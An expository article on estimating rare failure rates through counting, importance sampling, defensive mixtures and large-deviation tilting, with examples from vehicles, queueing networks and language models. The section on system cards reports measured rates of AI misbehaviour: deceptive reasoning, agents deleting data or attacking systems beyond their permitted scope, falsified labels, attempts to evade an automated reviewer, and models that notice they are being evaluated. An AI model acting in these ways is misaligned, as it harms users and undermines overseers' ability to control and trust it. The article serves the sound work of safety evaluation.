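# Estimating rare failure rates with importance sampling and conditioned stress tests

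## Why counting does not measure rare failures

Rare-event estimation is the part of statistics and simulation that deals with outcomes so infrequent that an ordinary number of trials will usually contain none of them. Safety engineers use it to estimate how often automated vehicles and aircraft collision-avoidance systems will fail in use, and researchers have more recently begun to apply it to large language models. Running a system many times and counting the failures becomes impractical as failures become rare, so most of the methods draw test cases from a distribution in which failures are common and then correct the estimate for the change in distribution.

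### What a failure rate is

The *input process* is the random source of everything the tested system encounters or samples. The *failure region* is the set of inputs, or of whole trajectories, that count as failures under a fixed criterion. The *failure rate*, written μ, is the probability that one draw from the input process is in the failure region.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this for machines that move through a physical environment. Disturbances x enter a simulated environment with probability density p(x), a function f turns a sequence of disturbances into a sequence of states, and a safety property ψ separates acceptable state sequences from the rest. The failure rate μ is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when f(x) violates ψ and 0 otherwise. In one of the survey's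 examples, ψ requires that the test vehicle not collide with pedestrians. The disturbances might be the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. The failure region contains every sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision, and μ is the probability that a randomly drawn drive falls in that region.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to complete one missing expression in a Python function that compares two secret tokens. A parser labels a completion secure if it uses a library function that compares the tokens in constant time, and a failure if it uses a plain equality test, because the running time of that test can leak information about the secret. The prompt is fixed, so all the randomness comes from the model, which computes a probability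 for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. The same prompt can therefore produce a secure line on one run and a faulty line on the next.

In ordinary use, both the input and the output the system draws for it are random. If r(x) is the probability of failure given input x, then the overall failure rate μ is the average of r(x) over the inputs that arrive. A failure rate of one in a million can come from one prompt in a million that always fails, or from a model that fails one time in a million on every prompt. Running a fixed set of prompts repeatedly will eventually produce a failure in the second case, but probably never in the first, because the set is unlikely to include a prompt that fails.

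Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, argue that safety evaluations have mostly varied the prompts and taken one or a few outputs for each. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The larger figures are shares of requests, and the share of answers that are harmful may be tiny. If each answer to a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 answers will be.

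A failure rate is always measured per unit, such as a mile or a trip, and the choice of unit can change the number a great deal. A car that crashes with probability one in a million per mile crashes about once in 100,000 ten-mile trips. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the testing company Gray Swan found that hidden malicious instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate per attack would be about 0.16%.

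### The error of a count

The counting estimator takes N independent draws from the input process and divides the number of failures by N. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals μ. Each run contributes a 0 or a 1 with variance μ(1 − μ), so the estimate has standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/N). Dividing by μ gives the *relative error*:

√((1 − μ)/(Nμ))

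For small μ this is close to 1/√(Nμ), one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 observed failures, whatever the rate. If μ is one in a million, a tester needs about 100 million runs to see that many. At one run per second, a single machine would take more than three years. A failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs, and a person or a program has to label each one. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand rollouts (complete runs of a model) to measure the token-comparison failure directly in two versions of Qwen3-8B.

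A small test budget usually produces no failures. Two thousand rollouts of either version typically returned none, and as Reichherzer and colleagues put it, "zero is not a rate". A run of zero failures does, however, set an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is μ, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − μ)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very nearly 3/N because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. With 2,000 clean runs, a tester can rule out only rates above about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

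A 2,000-run test with no failures is weak evidence about a rare failure. A system with a failure rate of one in a million passes such a test 99.8% of the time, and a system ten times worse passes it 98% of the time. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two systems or show whether a safety fix made the failure rarer. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes about three million runs with no failures.

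### Small rates at large scale

Such rates matter because people use the systems so often. At a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures in a million uses is one. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. Angell and colleagues give the same example but set the chance of a failure equal to the expected count of one, an approximation that holds only when the expected count is far below one.

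The 63% chance of at least one failure in a million uses assumes that failures are independent. If many users copy the same faulty prompt template, failures arrive in clusters. The expected number is still one per million uses, but a million uses with no failure becomes more likely.

Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. In one billion uses, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times. The 2,000-run test only limits the failure rate to 0.15%, which allows an expected 1.5 million failures in the same billion uses.

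### How developers count today

Developers of language models mostly measure rare misbehaviour by sampling and counting, and they publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model's release. In an early example, the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported using another language model as a monitor to check 102,443 of o1's written chains of reasoning, on synthetic prompts. The monitor flagged 180 (0.17%) as deceptive, and OpenAI attributed 46 of these to relatively harmless causes. A count of 180 has a relative sampling error of only 7%, so the larger uncertainty was in the labels. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal test set. This accuracy figure is not enough to determine how many of the 180 flags were correct, because a monitor that wrongly flagged just 0.2% of honest answers would have produced more than 180 false flags.

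One count in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is based on 49 runs, and another on more than 54,000. For the largest, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each earlier conversation fixed and had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded each turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

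The table below lists this count with others from the same card. The last column, computed for this report, gives an exact 95% interval where failures occurred and the 3/N limit where none did.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures / runs | Observed rate | 95% interval or upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Codex tasks, level 3 or higher | 34 / 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Simulated Codex tasks, level 4 | 0 / 54,218 | 0 | 0.0055% |
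| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | 17 / 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| The same, with the harm of false labels explained | 0 / 20,000 | 0 | 0.015% |
| Attacks beyond the permitted scope (UK AI Security Institute) | 60 / 499 | 12% | 9% to 15% |
| The same, with internet access more explicitly forbidden | 2 / 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Misleading hints to an always-on agent | 0 / 151 | 0.00% | 2% |

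Counting works fairly well in the first row. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drew 73 flags at level 3 or higher on the same tasks, and the difference between 73 and 34 is too large to attribute to chance. The level 4 result rules out rates above roughly one in 18,000 tasks, but it can't show whether the rate is as low as one in a million. The last row reports "0.00%" to two decimal places, but 151 tasks are too few to measure a rate that precisely.

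The two tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, differed only in the wording of the rules given to the model, but the observed rate of attacks on systems outside the model's scope differed by a factor of thirty. Each rate applies only to the input process used in that test.

The choice of unit makes a similar difference in OpenAI's tests of "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI delivered 16,600 attack emails to the agents, in 100 rollouts of 166 each, and recorded no successful attack. The upper limit on the success rate is 3% if each rollout counts as one trial and 0.018% if each email does. The lower figure assumes that emails in the same agent's context are independent trials, which is doubtful because an agent that has detected one fraudulent message may be more likely to detect the next. In a second test, an attacking model rewrote its email after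 each failure, and none of 2,638 attempts succeeded. Those attempts formed 100 chains, so they were not independent either.

OpenAI does not state in the text how many runs produced some of its zeros, including the finding that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its commands. Without that number, a reader cannot compute an upper limit on the failure rate. OpenAI also warns against taking a clean result on this test as proof that the model would obey other restrictions elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, believes the low rates it saw are not substantial evidence either way, because the model's reasoning often included remarks that it was being evaluated. The intervals in the table cover only sampling error, not any difference between how a model behaves in tests and in use.

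OpenAI also publishes failure fractions on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and states that these error rates do not represent average production traffic. Such a set can show whether one model is better than another on hard cases. It cannot give μ, because the input process does not produce hard cases in that proportion, and the mix of inputs may change after release. OpenAI's later card for two newer models reports that they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

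### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Much of safety testing is a deliberate search for failures. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system until it misbehaves. For vehicles and aircraft, Corso and colleagues call this task *falsification*, which means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its safety property. They treat it as a separate task from estimating the probability of failure. The two tasks differ in who chooses the inputs. In falsification, an adversary chooses the disturbances freely, so a success proves that at least one failure exists. If the search succeeds on its five-hundredth attempt, that number depends on how effective the search is, and the failure rate in use could be one in fifty or one in a billion.

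Corso and colleagues also describe a task between these two, finding the *most likely* failure under a probability model of the disturbances. This task takes the input process into account, but it doesn't give the failure rate μ, which is the total probability of the failure region. Suppose a language model has one faulty completion with probability 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 others with probability 10⁻⁹ each. The most likely failure then accounts for about 1% of the failure rate.

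Reports of individual incidents have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. These cases show what can go wrong, but they can't give a failure rate without a count of all the cases in which a failure could have occurred. In OpenAI's red-teaming of dots, successful attacks typically needed considerable preparation, along with very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and testers often had difficulty reproducing them. OpenAI judged on those grounds that it could release the product. It may well be right that such failures are rare, but the red-teaming also did not estimate how rare.

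Testers can still estimate a failure rate from deliberately chosen cases if they know how much more often each case appears in the test than in the input process. They multiply each result by an importance weight that corrects for the difference. A human red-teamer who thinks of a clever attack doesn't know this ratio, so they can't calculate the weight.

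## Importance sampling and what makes it unbiased

*Importance sampling* estimates a failure rate under the target distribution p from test cases drawn from a different distribution, the proposal q. A case that is twice as likely under q as under p gets an importance weight of one half. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces the method's use for small probabilities to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

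### The estimator and its proof

A tester draws N cases x₁, …, x_N from q, runs the system on each, and computes

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here 1_F is the failure indicator (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so a safe case adds nothing to the sum and a failure adds its weight p/q. The expectation of one term is

E[1_F(x) · p(x)/q(x)] = Σ q(x) · 1_F(x) · p(x)/q(x), summed over all x with q(x) > 0

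= Σ p(x), summed over all x in F, = μ

The factor q(x) cancels, leaving the total target probability of the failures. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. An average of N such terms has the same expectation, so the estimator is unbiased for every N.

The second line is correct exactly when the first sum includes every failure that can happen in use, which means q(x) > 0 for every failure x with p(x) > 0. If the proposal can never produce certain failures, the estimate will on average equal μ minus their total probability, and more draws will not correct it. The proposal can give safe cases zero probability because they add nothing to μ.

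In Hesterberg's example, a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326 with probability 1%. Drawing from a normal distribution centred on 2.326 instead of 0 reduces the variance of the estimated probability by a factor of 37 compared with counting. The same draws are useless for estimating the probability that the variable stays below 2.326. In Hesterberg's simulations, the mean squared error of that estimate was roughly 600,000 times larger, because the shifted distribution rarely produces draws in the region where most of the original distribution's probability lies.

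The proof also assumes that the tester can calculate p(x)/q(x) exactly for every failure drawn. This is possible for a language model's outputs if the tester can read the token probabilities. The proof further assumes that q was fixed before the draws, so a tester who uses some draws to improve the proposal needs new ones for the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train an altered language model as the proposal and then draw a fresh set of outputs from it.

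An unbiased estimator can still be very inaccurate in any single run. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance. If the shifted proposal in Hesterberg's example had a variance of 0.4 instead of 1, it would still be positive everywhere, so the estimate would still be unbiased. But far out in the tail, q would shrink so much faster than p that p²/q would grow without limit, and the variance would be infinite.

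### The ideal proposal

One proposal has no variance at all. It is the target distribution restricted to the failure region and divided by μ so that its probabilities add up to 1:

q*(x) = p(x) · 1_F(x)/μ

Every draw from q* is a failure with weight p(x)/q*(x) = μ, so a single draw would give the exact failure rate. Hesterberg credits this result to Kahn and Marshall (1953).

A tester can't use q* directly, because calculating the weight requires μ, the number the test is meant to find. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, adds that it is quite unlikely that anyone could sample from q*. Even a tester who had failures sampled from q* would know only that they all had the same weight, not what it was. The same circularity arises when the system is a random process that unfolds over time. The ideal proposal is then the process conditioned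 to fail, and Zhang, Sahai and Marzouk (2022), in *A Koopman framework for rare event simulation in stochastic differential equations*, show that constructing it requires a function whose value at the starting point is the failure probability being estimated.

The ideal proposal is still a useful guide. A good proposal should produce failures often and make every failure more likely by about the same factor. Owen notes that testers generally can't be sure of getting close to zero variance, because the distributions they know how to sample from may not include one that resembles q*.

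### Two sources of variance

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimator into two terms that correspond to these two requirements. Let q(F) be the probability that a draw from the proposal is a failure. Let p_F and q_F be the target and the proposal, each conditioned on failure. Then

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [ (1 − q(F))/q(F) + χ²/q(F) ]

where χ² = Σ p_F(x)²/q_F(x) − 1, summed over the failures. This quantity, the chi-square divergence, is zero when the proposal produces the different failures in the same proportions as the input process, and it grows as the proportions diverge. The formula follows from the fact that the average squared weight of the failures, Σ p²/q over F, equals μ²(1 + χ²)/q(F). Subtracting μ² gives the variance of one draw.

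Yang and colleagues call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. Suppose a language model has only two failing answers to a prompt, A and B, and gives each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, so μ is one in a million. The table compares four proposals. The last column gives the number of draws needed for a relative error of 10%, which is 100 times the sum of the two terms.

| Proposal | q(A) | q(B) | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Draws needed |
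|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unaltered model | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 999,999 | 0 | 100 million |
| Fails 10% of the time, evenly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9 | 0 | 900 |
| Fails 10% of the time, mostly with A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 | 17.8 | 2,700 |
| Always fails, almost always with A | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0 | 2,499 | 250,000 |

The first row is ordinary counting. In the second row, A and B both have a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the only randomness left is in how many of the draws fail. One draw in ten fails under this proposal, which cuts the number of draws needed from 100 million to 900. The proposal in the last row produces failures ten times as often as the one in the second row but needs nearly 280 times as many draws.

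The last proposal can also give the tester a wrong estimate that looks precise. In a test of 1,000 draws, B has a 90% chance of never appearing. All 1,000 draws are then copies of A with identical weights, so the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true rate, with no visible spread. In most of the remaining tests B appears once, and its weight of 0.005 raises the estimate to 5.5 times the true rate. The average over many tests is still exactly μ, but a tester who runs only one will probably get an estimate that is too low.

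Yang and colleagues describe the same problem for real models, where there are far too many failing answers to list. The proposal rarely draws the failures that contribute most to χ², so an estimate of χ² from a finite batch is least reliable where coverage is worst. They conclude that the proposal may miss part of the failure region even when the observed weights agree.

### Normalising the weights

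Sometimes a tester knows p only up to a constant factor. A traffic model might give each scene a plausibility score, for example, when nobody can add up the scores of all possible scenes to turn them into probabilities. The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

μ̃ = Σ 1_F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The unknown constant multiplies both sums, so it cancels in the ratio. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) notes that this estimate is biased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. For example, with a single draw the weight cancels too, and the estimate is 1 if the draw is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Its average is then q(F), the failure rate of the proposal. With the even proposal that fails 10% of the time, this is 100,000 times the true rate.

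The estimator's bias falls as 1/N and its standard deviation as 1/√N, according to *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), which applies the estimator to noise in quantum computers. If the even proposal draws safe answers in their usual proportions, then at 1,000 draws the bias is about 0.1% of μ and the standard deviation is about 11% of μ.

A more serious difference is that the self-normalised estimator needs q to be positive wherever p is positive, whether or not the case fails, because the sum of the weights has to estimate the total probability of all cases. If the proposal draws only failures, the estimate is exactly 1, however many draws the tester makes.

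The best proposal for the self-normalised estimator is proportional to p(x) · |1_F(x) − μ|. For a failure rate, half the draws are then failures and half are safe, with each half distributed as it is under p. Even then the relative error is about 2/√N, so getting it down to 10% takes about 400 draws. Owen shows that the usual self-normalised estimator can never reach zero variance, although variants that draw separate samples for different parts of the calculation can approach it. Designers of adaptive samplers almost always overlook this proposal, according to *Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (2025). Hesterberg recommends the plain estimator for small probabilities, which seems right wherever the tester can compute p exactly.

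### Mixing in the target distribution

Hesterberg's main proposal is a safeguard against badly chosen proposals. In a *defensive mixture*, a fraction λ of the test cases come from the target distribution itself and the rest from another proposal q₀:

q(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)q₀(x)

Since q(x) is at least λp(x), the weight p(x)/q(x) is at most 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no case can have a weight above 10. The tester uses the mixture density to calculate every weight, regardless of which distribution produced the case. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5 and draws exactly λN cases from p, which is more accurate than choosing the source of each case at random.

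The mixture also satisfies the support condition, because p is one of its parts. The bound on the weights limits the variance. Hesterberg shows that, for large N, the self-normalised estimator's variance is at most 1/λ times that of counting. For small μ, nearly the same limit holds for the plain estimator, because the average squared weight of the failures is at most μ/λ.

The table shows Hesterberg's results for the normal variable that exceeds 2.326 with probability 1%. Each estimate used 40 draws, and the errors are mean squared errors in squared percentage points. Counting has an error of 2.475.

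| Proposal | Plain estimator | Self-normalised estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted normal only | 0.068 | 4.14 |
| 90% shifted, 10% target | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| 50% shifted, 50% target | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The self-normalised estimator did worse than counting when used with the shifted proposal alone. Few of the draws were ordinary safe values, and the large weights on those few made the denominator unstable. Mixing 10% of the target distribution into the proposal reduced the self-normalised estimator's error by a factor of 17 and hardly affected the plain estimator.

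This protection is limited when failures are very rare. A weight of 10 is ten million times a failure rate of one in a million, so capping the weights at 10 only keeps the test from becoming much worse than counting. In the two-answer example, the proposal that almost always gives A already produces B 200 times as often as the unaltered model does. Mixing in 10% of the unaltered model uses a tenth of the draws and adds almost nothing to the probability of B, so the number of draws needed rises from 250,000 to about 278,000.

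A better remedy for uneven coverage is to mix several proposals, each aimed at a different way of failing. Hesterberg tested this on a model of a power company's winter oil stocks, which had about a 0.3% chance of running out. Either one bad month or a combination of two or three poor ones could cause a shortage. For estimating the shortage probability, a mixture of the target and one proposal shifted towards high demand and low supply was 12 times as efficient as counting. Replacing that proposal with seven, one for each combination of the three months, raised this to 55 times. This approach requires knowing the ways of failing in advance, which was feasible with three months.

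### Long trajectories

Many of the systems under test make a long series of random choices. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product of step probabilities, and so is its weight:

w = p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})/q(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

For a language model, each step is one token, and small differences between the two distributions at each step can multiply into very large differences in weight.

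Suppose that the logarithm of each step's ratio is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the other steps. A typical step then changes the weight by about 10%. The variances of the logarithms add, so after 1,000 steps the log-weight has a variance of 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. If q covers all of p, the average weight under q must equal 1, so the mean of the log-weight must be −5. The weight's second moment, the average of its square, is then e^10, or about 22,000. It would be e, or about 2.7, after 100 steps and e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, after 10,000 steps.

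The median weight after 1,000 steps is e^−5, or about 0.007, even though the average is 1. Half of that average comes from trajectories with weights above 148, which occur about once in 1,300 runs, so a test of a few hundred runs will usually miss them.

The error in a failure-rate estimate depends on how much the weights vary *among the failures*. If the proposal makes every failing trajectory a million times more likely, every failure has a weight of one millionth, and longer trajectories don't increase the error. If the log-weights of the failures vary as in the calculation above, χ² is about 22,000, and a relative error of 10% takes more than two million runs even when every run fails. Leaving as many steps as possible unchanged therefore helps, because an unchanged step has a ratio of exactly 1 and adds no variation to the weights.

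Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, study this problem in a model from telecommunications. Jobs arrive at random, wait for a first server and then wait for a second. The failure rate they want to estimate is the long-run fraction of time that the whole system holds at least a given number of jobs.

The standard method starts with an empty system and makes arrivals frequent enough and the second server slow enough that the queues grow. Once their total length reaches the threshold, the simulation switches back to the original rates, so only the steps before that point affect the weight. But the queues can reach the threshold along many paths, and a change of rates that keeps the weights stable along one can make them grow extremely large along another. Earlier work had proved that for some arrival and service rates, including those Zhao and Chen chose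 for their tests, no fixed change of this kind is efficient as the threshold rises.

Zhao and Chen simulate 100,000 steps of a queue that is much busier than the original but still stable. They weight each state x, the number of jobs at each server, by π(x)/π̃(x), where π(x) and π̃(x) are the long-run fractions of time that the original and the busier queue spend in x. This weight depends only on the current state, so they don't have to multiply likelihood ratios along the path.

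These fractions are unknown for most queueing networks, so Zhao and Chen train a neural network to estimate their ratio. The training relies on a consistency condition. If the weights are correct, the current state's weight times the ratio for the next step must equal, on average, the next state's weight. This condition determines the weights only up to a constant, so Zhao and Chen use the self-normalised estimator.

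The method was tested on a queue for which an exact formula gives the true probability. The table shows the root mean squared error over 500 repetitions, divided by the true probability. The ranges cover three choices of the busier queue.

| Jobs in system | True probability | Path weights | Learned state weights | Exact state weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.17 |
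| At least 18 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.86 | 0.23 to 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| At least 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 3.24 | 0.45 to 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.26 |

The error of the path-weighted estimates grew quickly as the failure became rarer, while the learned weights stayed within a factor of three of the exact ones. But learned weights are approximate, so the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies, and the quality of the result depends on training. Zhao and Chen knew the true answer, so they could see that checking the consistency condition with only the simplest of their four types of test function gave errors of 1.2, 2.8 and 5.7, worse than with path weights.

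State weights also require a system that settles into a long-run pattern and reaches the same states by many routes. A language model's state is the entire text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. The weight of the state is therefore the same product as the weight of the path, so using state weights offers no advantage.

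## Large deviations and exponential tilting

The ideal proposal is the input process conditioned on failure, but testers can't use it because its weights depend on μ. They can instead use *large-deviation theory*, the branch of probability that studies how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink, to find the most likely way for a failure to happen. *Exponential tilting* then shifts the input process towards that kind of failure, which gives a practical proposal with weights that are easy to compute.

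### Cramér's theorem

The basic result, Cramér's theorem, concerns the average of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a run consists of n such draws and counts as a failure when their average is at least a, a threshold above the distribution's mean. The failure rate μ falls towards zero as n grows, and the theorem gives the speed. It uses the *log moment generating function*

Λ(θ) = ln E[e^(θX)]

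and the *rate function*

I(a) = the maximum over θ of θa − Λ(θ)

The theorem states that (1/n) ln μ approaches −I(a), so μ shrinks roughly like e^(−nI(a)).

The upper bound on μ has a short proof. Let S be the sum of the n draws. For any θ > 0, the quantity e^(θ(S − na)) is at least 1 in every failing run and positive in every other run, so its expectation is at least μ. That expectation equals e^(−n(θa − Λ(θ))), and choosing the θ that minimizes it gives μ ≤ e^(−nI(a)). The rest of the proof shows that μ is not much smaller than this bound.

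For a standard normal variable, Λ(θ) = θ²/2 and I(a) = a²/2. The bound on the probability that 16 standard normals average at least 1 is therefore e^(−8), or about 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. Their sum has a standard deviation of 4 and must reach 16, so the exact rate is the probability that a standard normal exceeds 4, which is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of the bound. Cramér's theorem gives only the exponent, so an estimate based on it alone can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

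The theorem also reflects a general principle that a rare event usually happens in the most likely of the ways it can. The 16 normals could average 1 if all of them were 1, or if one were 16 and the rest were 0. The probability density of the first combination is e^120, or about 10⁵², times that of the second. Nearly all failing runs therefore consist of many slightly raised values. This pattern requires tails thin enough that E[e^(θX)] is finite for some θ > 0. When the tails are heavier, a single enormous value is often the most likely cause.

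A similar principle applies to systems that move continuously under random noise. Mamede and Coghi (2026), in *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes*, consider a system that must reach a target region by a given time. If the noise is weak, the trajectories that succeed concentrate around one optimal path or several competing ones.

### The tilt that makes failure typical

Exponential tilting multiplies the original probability density by an exponential and rescales it so that the total is 1:

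p_θ(x) = p(x) · e^(θx − Λ(θ))

Tilting with θ > 0 makes large values more common. The mean of the tilted distribution is the derivative Λ′(θ). The θ that achieves the maximum in the rate function satisfies Λ′(θ) = a, so computing the exponent also gives the tilt that moves the mean to the threshold. For a component that breaks with a fixed probability, tilting raises that probability. For a standard normal, it moves the mean from 0 to θ and leaves the variance at 1.

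The importance weight of a whole run is

w = e^(−θS + nΛ(θ))

The weight depends on the draws only through their sum S. In a failing run, S is at least na, so the weight is at most e^(−nI(a)).

In the example with 16 normals, the tester draws each value from a normal distribution with mean 1, so the average reaches 1 in half of the runs. The second moment of one run's contribution is e^16 times the probability that a standard normal exceeds 8, or about 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. This is 5.51 times μ², so its variance is 4.51 times μ². A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 450 runs, compared with about 3.2 million for counting.

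Most of the remaining variance comes from the weights, whose dispersion contributes 3.51 to the factor of 4.51, while event scarcity contributes 1. Among failures, the sum averages 16.9 under the input process but 19.2 under the proposal, so the tilted runs overshoot.

### Two standards of efficiency

Variance can't be negative, so an unbiased estimator's second moment is at least μ². If μ shrinks like e^(−nI), the second moment can't shrink faster than e^(−2nI). An estimator is *asymptotically efficient* if its second moment shrinks at this maximum rate. The second moment of counting equals μ, so it shrinks at only half that rate. The tilt for an average above a threshold is asymptotically efficient because every failing run has a weight of at most e^(−nI(a)), which bounds the second moment by e^(−2nI(a)).

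*Bounded relative error* is a stricter standard, which requires the relative error of a single run to stay below a fixed limit however rare the failure becomes. The same number of runs is then always enough. The normal example meets only the weaker standard, as the following calculation for an average of at least 1 shows.

| Normals averaged | Failure rate μ | Runs for 10% error, counting | Runs for 10% error, tilted |
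|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 450 |
| 64 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 930 |
| 256 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁵⁹ | 1,900 |

The number of tilted runs needed grows with the square root of n, which hardly matters here. But an estimator whose ratio of second moment to μ² grew like e^(√n) would also be asymptotically efficient, and at n = 400 it would need about 49 billion runs for a 10% relative error. Asymptotic efficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that an estimator is practical at any particular failure rate.

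Guyader and Touchette (2020), in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling*, give conditions under which a proposal, tilted or not, is asymptotically efficient. The conditions depend on the joint large deviations of the importance weight and the quantity that defines the failure. Efficient proposals are hard to construct in practice, so Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, use large-deviation theory to study estimators whose proposals are not necessarily optimal.

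Proofs of bounded relative error exist for some problems. *Efficient Importance Sampling for Binary Contingency Tables* (Blanchet, 2009) is about counting the tables of zeros and ones with given row and column totals. Filling each column at random with the right number of ones rarely gives the right row totals, so the count depends on a rare-event probability. Blanchet proves that a proposal resembling the conditional distribution keeps the relative error bounded as the tables grow, provided the row totals are bounded and the column totals don't grow too fast. Other researchers had already found that a related method can take exponentially long when the totals may grow arbitrarily.

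### When there are two ways to fail

The bound on the weights no longer holds if the system can also fail in the opposite direction. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples in which the most natural tilt provably leads to an estimator whose variance shrinks more slowly than that of counting, grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In all of them, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

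In a small version of the problem, each run draws a single standard normal Z and fails if Z is above 4 or below −4.2. The upper tail has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower tail 1.33 × 10⁻⁵, so the true failure rate is 4.50 × 10⁻⁵. The most likely failure is just above 4, which suggests a proposal with mean 4.

This proposal is positive everywhere, so it meets the support condition and the estimator is unbiased. But it produces a value below −4.2 only about once in 8 × 10¹⁵ draws, so almost every experiment misses the lower tail and gives an estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30% too low. With 1,000 draws, the typical 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.58 × 10⁻⁵ and excludes the true rate, and taking more draws only narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

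The rare exceptions, draws below −4.2, keep the average correct because each has a weight of at least 59 billion. If one occurred in a test of a billion draws, it would raise the estimated probability to more than 59. The true variance of a single draw is about 3.7 million, so a relative error of 10% would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ draws. Counting would need 2.2 million draws for the same relative error.

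Large-deviation theory suggests this proposal because it describes the limit in which failures become extremely rare. The example is equivalent to asking whether the average of 16 normals is above 1 or below −1.05. With 64 normals and the same thresholds, the lower tail accounts for only 3.5% of the failure rate instead of 30%. Its share continues to shrink as the number of normals grows, so it does not affect the exponent of the failure rate. But the variance of the estimate from a single run rises from 3.7 million to about 2 × 10²⁷, even though failures have become far rarer.

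Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Uniformly Recurrent Markov Chains*, observed the same behaviour in simulations. Their system takes the values 1 and −1. From 1 it stays or switches with equal probability, and from −1 it always returns to 1, so its long-run average is one third. A run of 60 steps fails if its average is at least one half (probability 2.44%) or at most one sixth (0.83%), so the total failure probability is 3.27%.

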